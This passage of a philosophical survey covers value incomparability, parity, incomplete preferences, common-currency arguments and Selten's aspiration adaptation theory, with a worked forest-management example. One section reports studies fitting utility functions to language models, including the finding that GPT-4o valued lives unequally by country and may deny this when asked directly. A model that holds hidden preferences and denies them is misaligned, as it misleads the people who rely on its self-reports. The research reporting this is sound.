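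The problem extends to very different options because a chain of small improvements can link them. If two clarinet careers that differ by ten dollars in salary are both incomparable with some legal career, the same should be true of the next two up the salary scale, and so on. Strong Monotonicity would then imply that either all the careers in the chain are good or none are. A believer in incomparability could say that the chain breaks exactly where careers become good. But the same reasoning applies to "very good" and "extremely good", so there would have to be many such breaks, and a ten-dollar difference in salary doesn't explain where they fall.

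*In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg, 2025) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparability. One way to resist these arguments is to explain why the principle sounds right even though it has exceptions. Suppose a plan is good if it beats a benchmark of (2,55) at every rate the manager considers reasonable, from 8 to 18. The table gives the scores at the two ends of this range.

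| Plan | Rate of 8 | Rate of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| (2,55), the benchmark | 71 | 91 |
| (3,50) | 74 | 104 |
| (3,40) | 64 | 94 |
| (1,70) | 78 | 88 |

By this definition, the plan (3,50) is good and (1,70) is not, because (1,70) falls below the benchmark at a rate of 18. Yet (3,50) is not better than (1,70), because it scores lower at a rate of 8. Strong Monotonicity therefore fails. It would hold if "not good" meant "below the benchmark at every reasonable rate". People who call something "not good" may usually have such a clear case in mind.

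However, a defender of vagueness could accept this reply and nearly the whole account, because a plan that counts as good at some reasonable rates and not at others looks very much like a borderline case of "good". Dorr and colleagues think apparent cases of incomparability are borderline cases of vague words. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl derive further controversial conclusions from Comparability and acknowledge that some readers will take these as reasons to reject it.

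An agent can have preference gaps in a technical sense even if Comparability is true. Dorr and colleagues exclude stipulated relations, such as logicians' use of "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", and phrases such as "at least as interested in every subject". A manager who prefers one plan to another only when it dominates the other uses such a relation. Comparability rules out her gaps only if "prefers" has its everyday meaning of "wants more".

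### A fourth relation, or none

Chang accepts that neither plan is better and that they are not equally good, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She holds that two options are comparable if there is some positive relation between them, meaning one that describes how the options relate rather than how they don't. She proposes "on a par" as a fourth such relation, alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good".

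Chang compares Mozart and Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before in one respect, running from Michelangelo down to someone who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that one small difference in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

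A critic can reject Chang's principle that a small difference never destroys comparability. If the principle were true, a long series of small differences could not destroy comparability either, so anyone who accepts it already accepts much of what a believer in incomparability denies.

It is also unclear what parity is. Chang suggests that two options on a par differ in value without the difference favouring either of them, much as London is 345 miles from Glasgow without either city being "more distant". Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, objects that distance belongs to a pair of places, whereas goodness belongs to each option separately. He offers a definition that uses only "better than". It starts from a relation he calls "almost better than". An option c is almost better than b if it is not better than b but meets at least one of two conditions:

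- everything better than c is also better than b;
- c is better than everything that b is better than.

Two options are on a par if neither is better than the other and some third option, C, meets one of two conditions. Either C is better than one of them and almost better than the other, or one of them is better than C and the other is almost better than C.

Suppose the manager counts one plan as better than another when it scores at least as high at every rate from 8 to 18, and higher at some rate. Then (3,40) and (1,70) meet Carlson's definition. The connecting plan is (3,53). It is better than (3,40) and better than every plan that (1,70) is better than, but it is not better than (1,70) itself, because it scores one point less at a rate of 8. Carlson does not claim that any options are on a par, only that the definition fits if Chang is right about how parity works. Someone who believes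 in incomparability could accept that the pattern exists but use Raz's word for it.

Raz holds that no comparison is true in such cases. Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, also defends incomparability, but he argues that it takes more than values that lack a common unit. Neither value can be clearly more important than the other, and the options must differ significantly on each. In his main example, a health service can treat only 500 of 1,000 patients. Half of them are seriously ill and would each gain one quality-adjusted life year, a measure that combines length and quality of life. The other half are less ill but would each gain two. Boot argues that need and benefit have no determinate weights, so an impartial official cannot fully justify either choice.

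Parity and incomparability differ in practice here. According to the encyclopedia entry, defenders of parity hold that a positive relation between two options is enough to make a rational choice between them possible. Boot considers the official's justification incomplete. A forest manager with no official duty to justify herself might act the same way on either view.

### A set of utility functions

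The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz counts one option as better than another if rationality requires everyone to prefer it, and two options as on a par if rationality permits preferring either one. Alan Hájek and Rabinowicz later compared the permissible rankings to the members of a jury, and a person who feels torn to someone with several disagreeing jurors in her head.

Economists developed a similar idea for preferences. The agent has a set U of utility functions rather than a single one, and

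X ≽ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every function u in U.

She therefore prefers X to Y if every function scores X at least as high as Y and at least one scores it higher. If every function scores X and Y equally, she is indifferent. If one function scores X higher and another scores Y higher, she has a preference gap.

In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for choices under risk. He showed that, with suitable versions of the other conditions, there is still a utility function that gives X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y. But X may also have the higher expected utility when she does not rank the two, so the function does not show which pairs she leaves unranked. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in *Expected Utility Theory without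 the Completeness Axiom* (2004) by using a set of functions. They showed that if preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that the agent finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

Now suppose a manager accepts every rate w from 15 to 25. The difference between two plans' scores is linear in w, so a plan that scores higher at both 15 and 25 also scores higher at every rate in between. We therefore only need to compare the plans at those two rates.

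| Plan | Score at w = 15 | Score at w = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| (1,70) | 85 | 95 |
| (2,60) | 90 | 110 |
| (3,40) | 85 | 115 |
| (4,10) | 70 | 110 |

She has a gap between (2,60) and (3,40), because (2,60) scores higher at 15 and (3,40) scores higher at 25. She prefers each of them to both (1,70) and (4,10), although (3,40) ties with (1,70) at 15 and (2,60) ties with (4,10) at 25. If she required a strictly higher score from every function, those two pairs would become gaps too. She also has a gap between (1,70) and (4,10), but it does not affect her choice.

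Her gap between (2,60) and (3,40) passes the small-improvement test. Adding three species to (3,40) gives (3,43), which scores 88 and 118, still behind (2,60) at one end and ahead at the other. She would prefer it only after five extra species. A manager with a single rate of 20 would be indifferent between (2,60) and (3,40), so one extra species would be enough to make that manager prefer the improved option.

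In this example, setting w to 18 gives a function of Aumann's kind. The four plans score 88, 96, 94 and 82, and these scores are consistent with all her preferences. But the function also ranks (2,60) above (3,40), and she does not.

The width of the range determines how many gaps she has. If she narrows it to a single rate, she has an ordinary utility function and no gaps. If she widens it to include every positive rate, she prefers one plan to another only when it dominates the other, and all four plans in the table become unranked. The set-of-functions model therefore covers every case from a fixed exchange rate to no information about exchange rates.

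### Choosing without a best option

An agent with gaps in its preferences may have no option that is at least as good as all the others. The usual rule for such an agent is maximality, which permits any option unless the agent prefers another available option to it. In the forest example, (2,60) and (3,40) are both maximal, so the manager may choose either. When preferences are complete, the maximal options are the best ones.

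If there are finitely many options and preferences are transitive, at least one option is maximal, meaning that no other option is preferred to it. Suppose the manager starts with any plan and switches whenever she prefers another. Transitivity prevents her from returning to a plan she has left, so she must eventually reach a maximal one. An agent with gaps in her preferences can therefore always choose a maximal option, although there may be more than one and no rule for choosing between them.

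Maximality can also allow options that are not best according to any single function. Suppose a fifth plan gives an income halfway between levels 2 and 3 and keeps 49 species. It scores 86.5 at w = 15, which is more than (3,40), and 111.5 at w = 25, which is more than (2,60). The manager therefore prefers neither of those plans to the fifth, so the fifth is maximal. But it is not the best plan at any rate. At w = 20, for instance, it scores 99 and the other two score 100. Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which excludes the fifth plan because it allows only options that are best according to at least one of the agent's functions.

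A defender of maximality might reply that the fifth plan is a fair compromise for someone who is torn. But if the manager thinks one of her rates is correct and doesn't know which, she knowingly picks a plan that is not the best. Whether a trader could exploit an agent who follows maximality is a separate question.

### Can an optimising agent recognise a gap?

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot recognise incomparable options because of the way they pursue several objectives. He calls this the Identification Problem. Engineers usually use one of two methods. In scalarised optimisation, the agent gives each option a single score, such as a weighted sum, so any two options come out as better, worse or equal. In Pareto optimisation, the agent finds the options that no other option dominates, known as the Pareto front.

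A Pareto front contains many unranked options, but it doesn't show which of them have a gap between them. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on a front, since each achieves something the other does not, though nobody would find the choice hard. Someone may also be indifferent between two options on a front. In the forest example, the same four plans are on the front whether the manager has a single rate of 20, and so is indifferent between (2,60) and (3,40), or a range of rates from 15 to 25, and so has a gap between them.

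Measures of an AI system's uncertainty do not help identify incomparable options either. One such measure is policy entropy, which is high when the system gives its possible actions similar probabilities. The system could give two actions equal probability because they are equally good, because they are incomparable, or because it lacks information.

Large language models are a more difficult case for Wang because they can write that a choice is hard. He argues that a model asked to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona plays the role of a decision-maker by predicting text and does not weigh objectives of its own. This argument depends on a contested view of what counts as choosing. He also says researchers who treat the models as decision-makers have not tested whether the models can distinguish incomparability from equality.

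Wang thinks the problem also affects how AI systems learn what people want. Suppose somebody goes to Lisbon. She may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily because she had no preference, or formed a preference only after long thought. A system that sees only her choice cannot tell these cases apart. He concedes that older software has the same limitation, and that a self-driving car would be dangerous if it handed every hard choice to its passenger. He considers the problem more serious when an agent has broad responsibilities, little supervision and time to consider its choices.

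Wang suggests solving this with a form of the set-of-functions model, in which the agent would have several reward models that each weight its objectives slightly differently. The agent would prefer an option only if every model ranked it first, and would treat the choice as hard if the models disagreed. Wang presents this as a conceptual proposal and has not built or tested it.

The proposal overcomes the limits of a single weighted sum and of an ordinary Pareto front. The agent can distinguish a preference from a gap by checking whether the scores conflict, as in the forest table. It can also do this by Pareto optimisation if its two objectives are the scores at w = 15 and w = 25 instead of income and species. The only plans on this new front are (2,60) and (3,40), and each scores higher than the other at one of these weights, so there is a gap between them. The Identification Problem therefore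 comes from what engineers ask the agent to optimise, not from optimisation itself.

Distinguishing gaps from indifference is harder if each function has a constant rate. Two different plans can have the same score at one rate but not at two different rates, so an agent with more than one rate cannot be indifferent between plans that differ in income or species. But a person might have a gap between (1,70) and (4,10) and still be truly indifferent between (2,60) and (3,40). To represent her, the agent would need functions with varying rates that all value the step from level 2 to level 3 at exactly 20 species but disagree about the other steps.

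With a range, designers who find it hard to justify one exact rate have to justify two exact limits instead. For example, with rates from 15 to 25, the manager has a gap between (2,60) and (3,44) but prefers (3,45) to (2,60).

The agent also cannot tell from conflicting scores why they conflict. An engineer who believes that one rate between 15 and 25 is correct, but does not know which, could give the agent the same functions as an engineer who believes that no rate is correct. Wang stresses this difference when he contrasts his proposal with robust optimisation, which assumes a correct set of weights and guards against uncertainty about them. To know whether more information could settle the choice, the agent would have to learn what the range of rates represents, from its designers or in some other way. Wang treats it as a further problem whether an agent that has recognised a hard choice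 could resolve it by changing its own objectives.

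## Must an agent have one internal scale in order to act?

An agent with preference gaps still has to act. Many biologists, psychologists and economists infer that an agent must compare its goals on a single scale, or "common currency", at least when it acts. If they are right, a forest manager with a range of exchange rates must settle on one whenever she picks a plan, whether or not she notices.

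The argument is easiest to see with an animal that spots a predator while feeding. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, traces it back at least to the physiologist Charles Sherrington and cites a 1975 version by McFarland and Sibly. Some call it the "final common path" argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Hunger and fear compete for the same muscles, and the animal cannot eat and flee at once.
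2. Something must therefore settle which motive controls the muscles.
3. To settle this, the animal must compare how strong its motives are.
4. It can only compare them on a common scale.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2. Spurrett describes a giant sea slug that eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including the eggs of other slugs, but not its own eggs while it is laying them. During laying, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving. This settles the conflict between feeding and reproducing without any comparison of the two.

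The argument is stronger for animals that make graded trade-offs. Suppose that the hungrier an animal is, the closer it lets a predator come before it flees. It could use a list of distances, one for each level of hunger. But with ten motives, each at one of ten levels, a complete list would need ten billion entries. An animal that gave every level of every motive a value and added them up would need only 100 values, although simple addition works only if the motives do not affect each other's importance. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) argues that a common scale is an efficient way to encode countless trade-offs and adjust them with experience, and calls this the "How else?" argument. It gives us a reason to expect a scale in animals with many interacting needs, but it does not show that an animal needs one to act.

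### A scale in the choices and a scale in the head

Spurrett separates two claims about common currencies. The behavioural claim is that some single ranking fits the agent's choices. The mechanical claim is that the agent internally represents values on one scale and uses this information to select actions. Economists who derive a utility function from consistent preferences need only the behavioural claim.

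A utility function can describe an agent's behaviour even if the agent has no internal scale, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an animal flees whenever a predator is within ten metres and otherwise eats. It behaves as if it ranked safety above food when a predator is that close and below food the rest of the time. We can describe this with a utility function, but the animal needs only a rule about distance.

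Conversely, an agent can compute values on one scale and still make choices that fit no fixed ranking of its options. Suppose an animal values a reward in inverse proportion to its delay, a pattern that behavioural psychologists have accepted in their models. Offered 10 drops of juice in one minute or 15 drops in two, it computes values of 10 and 7.5 and picks the smaller reward. If both deliveries were ten minutes later, the values would be about 0.9 and 1.25, and it would pick the larger one.

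An economist could restore a single ranking by treating 10 drops in one minute and 10 drops in eleven minutes as different options. This is reasonable here because the new ranking predicts many other choices. But we can fit a utility function to any behaviour if we have enough freedom to redescribe the options. For example, if the manager chooses (2,60) in January and (3,40) in March, we could say that she values species more in January.

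Edmonds objected in 1997 that this kind of explanation is circular if we define the utility function by the same choices it is supposed to explain and predict. He thinks a utility function is useful only if, once worked out in one context, it predicts what the agent does in another. He accepts that this may happen in restricted domains, but sees no evidence that it happens in general.

Edmonds gives the example of a chess player early in a game. She wants to win but cannot work out all the consequences of a move, so she judges positions by rough indicators, such as the number of pieces she has, the number of central squares she controls and the time left on her clock. How much material she would give up for control of the centre varies with the position and the opponent. Edmonds adds that it might even differ between two matches that reach the same position against the same opponent. He concludes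 that the trade-off results from her deliberation and does not explain it.

The variation between positions is weaker evidence than he suggests. A player who cared only about her chance of winning would also value a central square more in some positions than in others, so her exchange rates between the indicators would vary even though she had one scale. Spurrett uses a conventional chess program as an example of a common currency in the mechanical sense, because it assigns a value to each possible future position and uses these values to select a move. The program's scoring rule also passes Edmonds's test, since it predicts moves in positions nobody has seen before. His stronger point is about the player who makes different trade-offs in the same position. We could call her answers noise around a hidden value, but then we need evidence for that value besides the answers themselves.

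### Looking for the scale in the brain

Brain recordings could provide such evidence. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises experiments in which monkeys chose between juices. The researchers first inferred the juices' relative values from the choices. For example, a monkey indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice values grape three times as much. They then recorded from cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. Some cells tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, some tracked which juice the monkey chose, and others tracked the value of the chosen juice.

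According to Sripada, brain scans show that activity in the human ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of many kinds of goods, including food, money, attractive faces and social gains. This activity also predicts the rates at which people exchange some of these goods. Levy and Glimcher's 2012 review of the case for a neural common currency is among the most cited statements of this view.

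A region that responds to both food and money need not use the same code for both. A scanner averages over many cells, so separate groups of cells for each good could produce overlapping signals. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* argues that overlap is not enough to show a shared code, and cites two other studies as stronger evidence. In these, researchers used patterns of activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to predict value or preferences across different categories of goods. But both studies used only rewards, and a better reward also attracts more attention, so the patterns might have reflected how noticeable an option was rather than how good it was.

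It is also uncertain whether choices depend on these signals. Electrically stimulating a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex can bias its choices. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found that switching off the medial part left choices unaffected, while Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, defend a role for the region in comparing values. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that lesion and inactivation studies conflict, and that several other brain regions also represent value. If other regions can take over, switching off one may have little effect even when the animal uses a common scale, so the mechanical claim is hard to test this way.

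### Choosing without stored values

In 2021 Hayden and Niv argued that an agent can choose well without calculating the value of its options. According to Sripada, one of their arguments concerns policy gradient algorithms, a family of learning methods that may also operate in the brain. A program using such an algorithm starts with arbitrary probabilities for its possible actions. It acts, adds up the rewards that follow, and raises the probabilities of actions that led to high totals. After training, it selects actions using only these probabilities. A program that has learned to play rock, paper, scissors well will play each a third of the time, but these probabilities don't measure what any action is worth.

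Sripada replies that the program still relies on a common currency while it learns. The total reward after each round is a single number that can combine different kinds of reward, such as food and safety, and it determines which probabilities go up. This seems right, but it changes the claim, because an agent that needed a single scale during training does not need one to act once it is trained.

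Hayden and Niv also point out that the brain has several systems for selecting actions, and that these don't all produce the same kind of output. Suppose one system assigns option A a value of 12 and option B a value of 4, while another only recommends B. These outputs have no common scale. Sripada suggests that the agent instead compares the systems, by estimating the value of following each one given its past accuracy, speed and mental effort. He cites experiments in which higher rewards for accuracy made people rely more on effortful planning, but only in tasks where planning improved accuracy. A simple rule of planning harder whenever the stakes are high would not produce this pattern.

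This is good evidence that people sometimes weigh costs and benefits when deciding how to decide, but it does not show that they must. Something has to trigger the comparison of systems, and if a fixed rule can do that, a fixed rule could also settle the conflict between them directly. Sripada himself treats the common currency as an empirical hypothesis that could be false in some domains.

### Fitting utility functions to language models

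With large language models, researchers can ask the same agent thousands of questions, and recent studies have tested both claims this way. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They told 23 models to say which of two outcomes they would prefer, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each question, usually ten times, and swapped the order of the outcomes to offset any habit of picking the first.

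The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by one unit and the variances add up to 1, it is about 84%.

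Larger models gave more consistent answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. The rankings from GPT-4o and its smaller version also stayed much the same when the researchers reworded the questions or translated them into other languages.

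Mazeika and colleagues used the same method to estimate exchange rates. They fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N units of each good, then found the quantities at which the curves for two goods give equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o's exchange rate was roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although they say the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly.

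They offer two kinds of evidence that the utilities are more than a summary of the answers. First, they trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. In larger models, these predicted preferences almost as well as the fitted utilities did. A probe shows that information about utility is present, but the mechanical claim also requires that the model uses it. Second, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Edmonds asked for this kind of test, although both tasks still ask the model to state a preference.

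Zhou and Ackerman (2026) moved further from the original questions in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven models in four domains, such as countries and political policies, which predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then gave the models four kinds of writing task and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Each prompt had two versions, one with an outcome the model ranked high and one with an outcome it ranked low. Three language models judged the resulting pairs without seeing which outcome each piece was written for.

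The table gives the share of non-tied comparisons that the first version won. The last column gives the number of model and task combinations, out of 28, in which the first version was reliably better.

| Comparison | Share won by the first version | Reliably better |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Instruction to try hard against no such instruction | 76.8% | 25 |
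| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The models could therefore write better, and the judges could tell, but the prospect of a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. Work that would fund a harmful outcome did worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. This may be because training has taught the models to hold back when a request looks harmful, which would require a rule about certain outcomes but not a scale for all of them.

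The result has limits, since a model may not treat a hypothetical sponsor as real, and people who prefer one charity to another don't necessarily write better essays for it. Still, a utility function that predicts answers to one kind of question and has no effect on effort is close to what Edmonds warned about. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on performance.

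Even within the same kind of question, a consistent order does not guarantee consistent exchange rates. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models that judged flights, flats and hotels for a person, given information about that person's tastes. Suppose a model answers that this person would pay at most $400 for flight A and $300 for flight B, and the tickets cost $350 and $280. The person would gain $50 from buying A and $20 from buying B, so B would have to become $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model is asked directly how much B's price would have to change and its answer is a fall of $80, no single dollar scale fits all three answers.

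Ford and colleagues averaged over repeated answers and still found large inconsistencies, especially between the two ways of asking. They assumed that a dollar always counts the same, but assumed nothing about how the features of a flight combine. Their result concerns the models' estimates of someone else's preferences, so it does not directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But it gives us a reason to check any exchange rate by asking for it in a second way.

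### Can a forced choice reveal a preference gap?

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have preference gaps, but a model that may only answer "A" or "B" cannot report one. They measure completeness by how decisively and consistently a model answers. A model that splits its answers evenly might be indifferent, have a gap, or always pick the first option, which produces an even split when the order is swapped. A decisive model might also have a gap but choose the same option every time. The researchers note that decisiveness alone does not show whether the preferences are coherent.

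*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes one way a person might answer when forced to compare options she finds incomparable. Each time, she draws a set of weights at random and chooses as if they were her own. To an observer, she seems to have complete preferences but limited rationality.

We can apply this to the manager who accepts any rate from 15 to 25 species per income step. Suppose that whenever she must choose, she draws a rate from this range, with every value equally likely. The table shows how often she picks the first plan, compared with a manager whose rate is exactly 20 and who tosses a coin when two plans tie.

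| Forced choice | Rate of exactly 20 | Rate drawn from 15 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| (3,40) or (2,60) | 50% | 50% |
| (3,43) or (2,60) | 100% | 80% |
| (3,45) or (2,60) | 100% | 100% |
| (3,43) or (3,40) | 100% | 100% |

The first row does not distinguish the two managers, but the second does, because the manager with the range still picks (2,60) whenever she draws a rate below 17. Repeated forced choices can therefore provide a version of the small-improvement test if we look at the exact percentages. To compute accuracy, Mazeika and colleagues first converted each percentage into a plain preference for one outcome, which would make 80% and 100% look the same.

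But the percentages do not show why the second manager wavers. She could produce the same percentages if her correct rate were 20 and she misjudged it by up to 5 in either direction. So forced choices alone cannot show that an agent has no gaps. Letting people or models answer "neither" would help, though a language model might give that answer because its training encourages caution.

### Acting without a common scale

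Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people have no universal scale of value. They point out that the amount people will pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have been given to spend, which would be surprising if people could convert pain and money into a common unit. Adding a third option can also change which of two others people prefer. They suggest this happens because the context changes which value people have in mind. A defender of an internal scale could say that the context instead changes how much weight people give each value, so these findings count more against fixed exchange rates than against internal scales in general.

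An agent could choose between options without putting its goals on one scale. Suppose a university is deciding between two lecturers. The first has an h-index, a measure based on citations of her research, of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. If research and teaching share no scale, the committee can compare the candidates on only one of them, or count the measures on which each candidate scores higher, which gives a tie here. The committee could also count how many targets each candidate meets. With targets of 35 for research and 6 for teaching, the second lecturer meets both and the first meets only one, so the committee can appoint the second without deciding how many h-index points a teaching point is worth.

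The committee still needs a source for its targets, and if it decides by one value alone, it has to choose which value. Walasek and Brown accept that no higher value can put these values in order, so the order must come from something else, such as habit or a rule. To act, then, an agent needs some procedure that ends in one action, which is a much weaker requirement than a common scale. It needs the equivalent of a scale if all its choices are to follow from one consistent set of trade-offs. Selten's agent uses an urgency order and a list of targets instead of a scale.

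## How does an agent adjust its targets one at a time?

Selten built his procedure on an idea from Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, in which an agent looks for an option that is good enough rather than the best one. Simon later called this satisficing. His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. She would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. But Simon points out that offers may arrive one at a time, and she may have to accept or refuse each before she sees the next. She can then compare an offer of $16,000 only with the lowest price she is willing to take.

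Simon also worked out how a seller could set the best acceptance price for each day. The calculation needs almost complete information about the probabilities of future offers. A seller without it can start with a high price and adjust it as she sees what offers come in.

Looking for a good enough option can save much work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game could unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked only for a clearly winning position, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play from each of the two positions he tried.

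Simon extended the idea to values with no "common denominator", such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. The agent sets a lowest satisfactory amount kᵢ for each value i, and an option is satisfactory if it provides at least kᵢ of every value. The agent doesn't need to assign weights to the values. However, there may be no satisfactory options, or many. Simon suggested that the agent's standards rise when it finds satisfactory options easily and fall when it doesn't, though a persistent agent would search more widely before lowering its standards. He did not specify which of several standards should change first, but Selten's theory does.

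### The procedure

Selten's agent divides each goal variable into steps. The forest manager might consider income targets of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and species targets of 10, 20 and so on up to 80. Every pair of targets is an aspiration level, and the 32 possible pairs make up her aspiration grid.

An aspiration level is feasible if some available plan meets or exceeds every target in it. In the forest, 18 of the 32 pairs are feasible, but the manager does not know this when she starts and can check only one pair at a time. Selten compares this to the top management of a firm asking its departments whether they can meet certain targets. The departments work out the prices and other details. Similarly, the manager can ask her forester whether he can meet a pair of income and species targets, and let him decide which trees to fell.

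She also needs an urgency order, which determines the target she tries to raise first, and a retreat variable, which is the goal whose target she lowers when she cannot meet them all. Rosenfeld and Kraus call these "local procedural preferences". They concern which step to take next, whereas ordinary preferences concern which plan is better. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with an aspiration level, such as last year's targets.
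2. If it is infeasible, lower the retreat variable's target by one step. Repeat until the targets are feasible.
3. Try to raise the most urgent target by one step. If the new targets are infeasible, try the next most urgent target instead, and so on.
4. After a successful raise, return to step 3 and try the most urgent target again.
5. When no target can go up, stop and carry out a plan that meets the targets.

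Selten called aspiration adaptation theory "a useful point of departure" and expected experiments to modify it (quoted in Rosenfeld and Kraus, 2011, *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*).

### Four runs in the forest

The forest can keep at most 70, 60, 40 and 10 species at income levels 1 to 4. The table lists every pair of targets the manager checks, in order, with the feasible pairs in bold.

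| Start | Rule | Pairs checked | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,20) | Income urgent | **(1,20)**, **(2,20)**, **(3,20)**, (4,20), **(3,30)**, (4,30), **(3,40)**, (4,40), (3,50) | (3,40) |
| (1,20) | Species urgent | **(1,20)**, **(1,30)**, **(1,40)**, **(1,50)**, **(1,60)**, **(1,70)**, (1,80), (2,70) | (1,70) |
| (2,50) | Income urgent | **(2,50)**, (3,50), **(2,60)**, (3,60), (2,70) | (2,60) |
| (4,40) | Retreat on species | (4,40), (4,30), (4,20), **(4,10)**, (4,20) | (4,10) |

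In the first run, the manager raises income to level 2 and then to level 3. The forester tells her that (4,20) is impossible, so she raises species to 30 instead. Income is still more urgent, so she tries it again, but (4,30) is impossible too. She raises species to 40. She can then raise neither target, so she stops.

In the last run, her targets start too high. She keeps the income target and lowers the species target three times before the forest can meet both. Income is then at the top of its scale, and she already knows (4,20) is infeasible. If she had lowered the income target instead, she would have reached (3,40) in one step and stopped there.

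The first and third runs have the same urgency order but end at different plans. Once the manager's targets are feasible, she never lowers one, so her starting targets act as minimum requirements. From (2,50) she cannot reach (3,40), because she would have to accept fewer than 50 species. Together, the four runs reach all four undominated plans in the forest. Her choice depends on where she starts and which target she moves first, whereas with a utility function it depended on the exchange rate w.

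She never stops at a pair of targets that another feasible pair dominates, because the dominating pair would be higher on at least one goal and she could raise that target by a step. She goes further than Simon's seller, who accepts the first satisfactory offer. Rosenfeld and Kraus describe an agent that turns to its second goal once it is satisfied with the first, but the agent in Selten's example does so only when she cannot raise the first target any further.

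They also contrast the procedure with hill-climbing and gradient descent, two computing methods that search for the best values of all the variables at once. But some hill-climbing programs also change one variable at a time, so the more important difference is that a hill-climbing program accepts a step only if it improves a single score, and Selten's agent has no such score.

### When the urgency order changes

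The urgency order can depend on the current targets. In his lecture, Selten traced a path on which a direction "becomes urgent" after the agent reaches a new aspiration level. For example, the forest manager might treat species as urgent while her species target is below 60, and income as urgent after that. From (1,20) she would raise species four times, to (1,60), and then income once, to (2,60). Neither (3,60) nor (2,70) is feasible, so she would stop. She could not have reached (2,60) from (1,20) with a fixed urgency order.

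Rosenfeld and Kraus use the word "local", which suggests that the retreat variable can change in the same way. A manager who starts from (4,40) might be willing to lower her species target to 30 but no further. Since (4,30) is still infeasible, she would then lower her income target to level 3. The pair (3,30) is feasible, and she could then raise her species target back to 40, reaching (3,40).

A single retreat variable may also not be enough. Suppose a new law made income level 4 impossible at any number of species. A manager who started from (4,40) and retreated only on species would reach (4,10), find it infeasible, and have no lower species target to try. She would need to retreat on income as well. In Selten's examples, lowering one target is always enough.

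### What the agent needs to know

The procedure is qualitative because the agent needs only an order of urgency and yes-or-no answers about feasibility. The manager only has to prefer more of each goal when the others stay the same. She does not have to know how much more urgent income is than species, or compare the value of an income step with that of ten species.

She could also replace the species targets 10, 20, 30 and so on with the letters A, B, C and so on, and she would still take the same steps in the same order. A manager who adds up income and species could not do this, because she needs the numbers to calculate her score.

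The agent needs to ask few questions even when the grid is large. With five goals and ten possible targets for each, there are 100,000 aspiration levels. If the agent starts with the lowest target on every goal, there are nine higher targets for each goal, or 45 in total, and it needs to ask about each at most once. When a raise fails, the agent can remember the failure and not ask again. Raising other targets first can't make that raise succeed, because a plan that met the higher targets would also have met the lower ones.

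The forester's answers must be correct, however. If the forester wrongly said in the first run that (3,20) was impossible, and the manager took this to rule out income level 3, she would raise species instead and end at (2,60). She would have no reason to suspect a mistake, since (2,60) is also undominated.

### Risk as a goal

The forest runs assume that the manager knows what each plan will deliver. When outcomes are uncertain, Selten's agent adds a goal variable that measures its exposure to risk, instead of calculating expected utilities.

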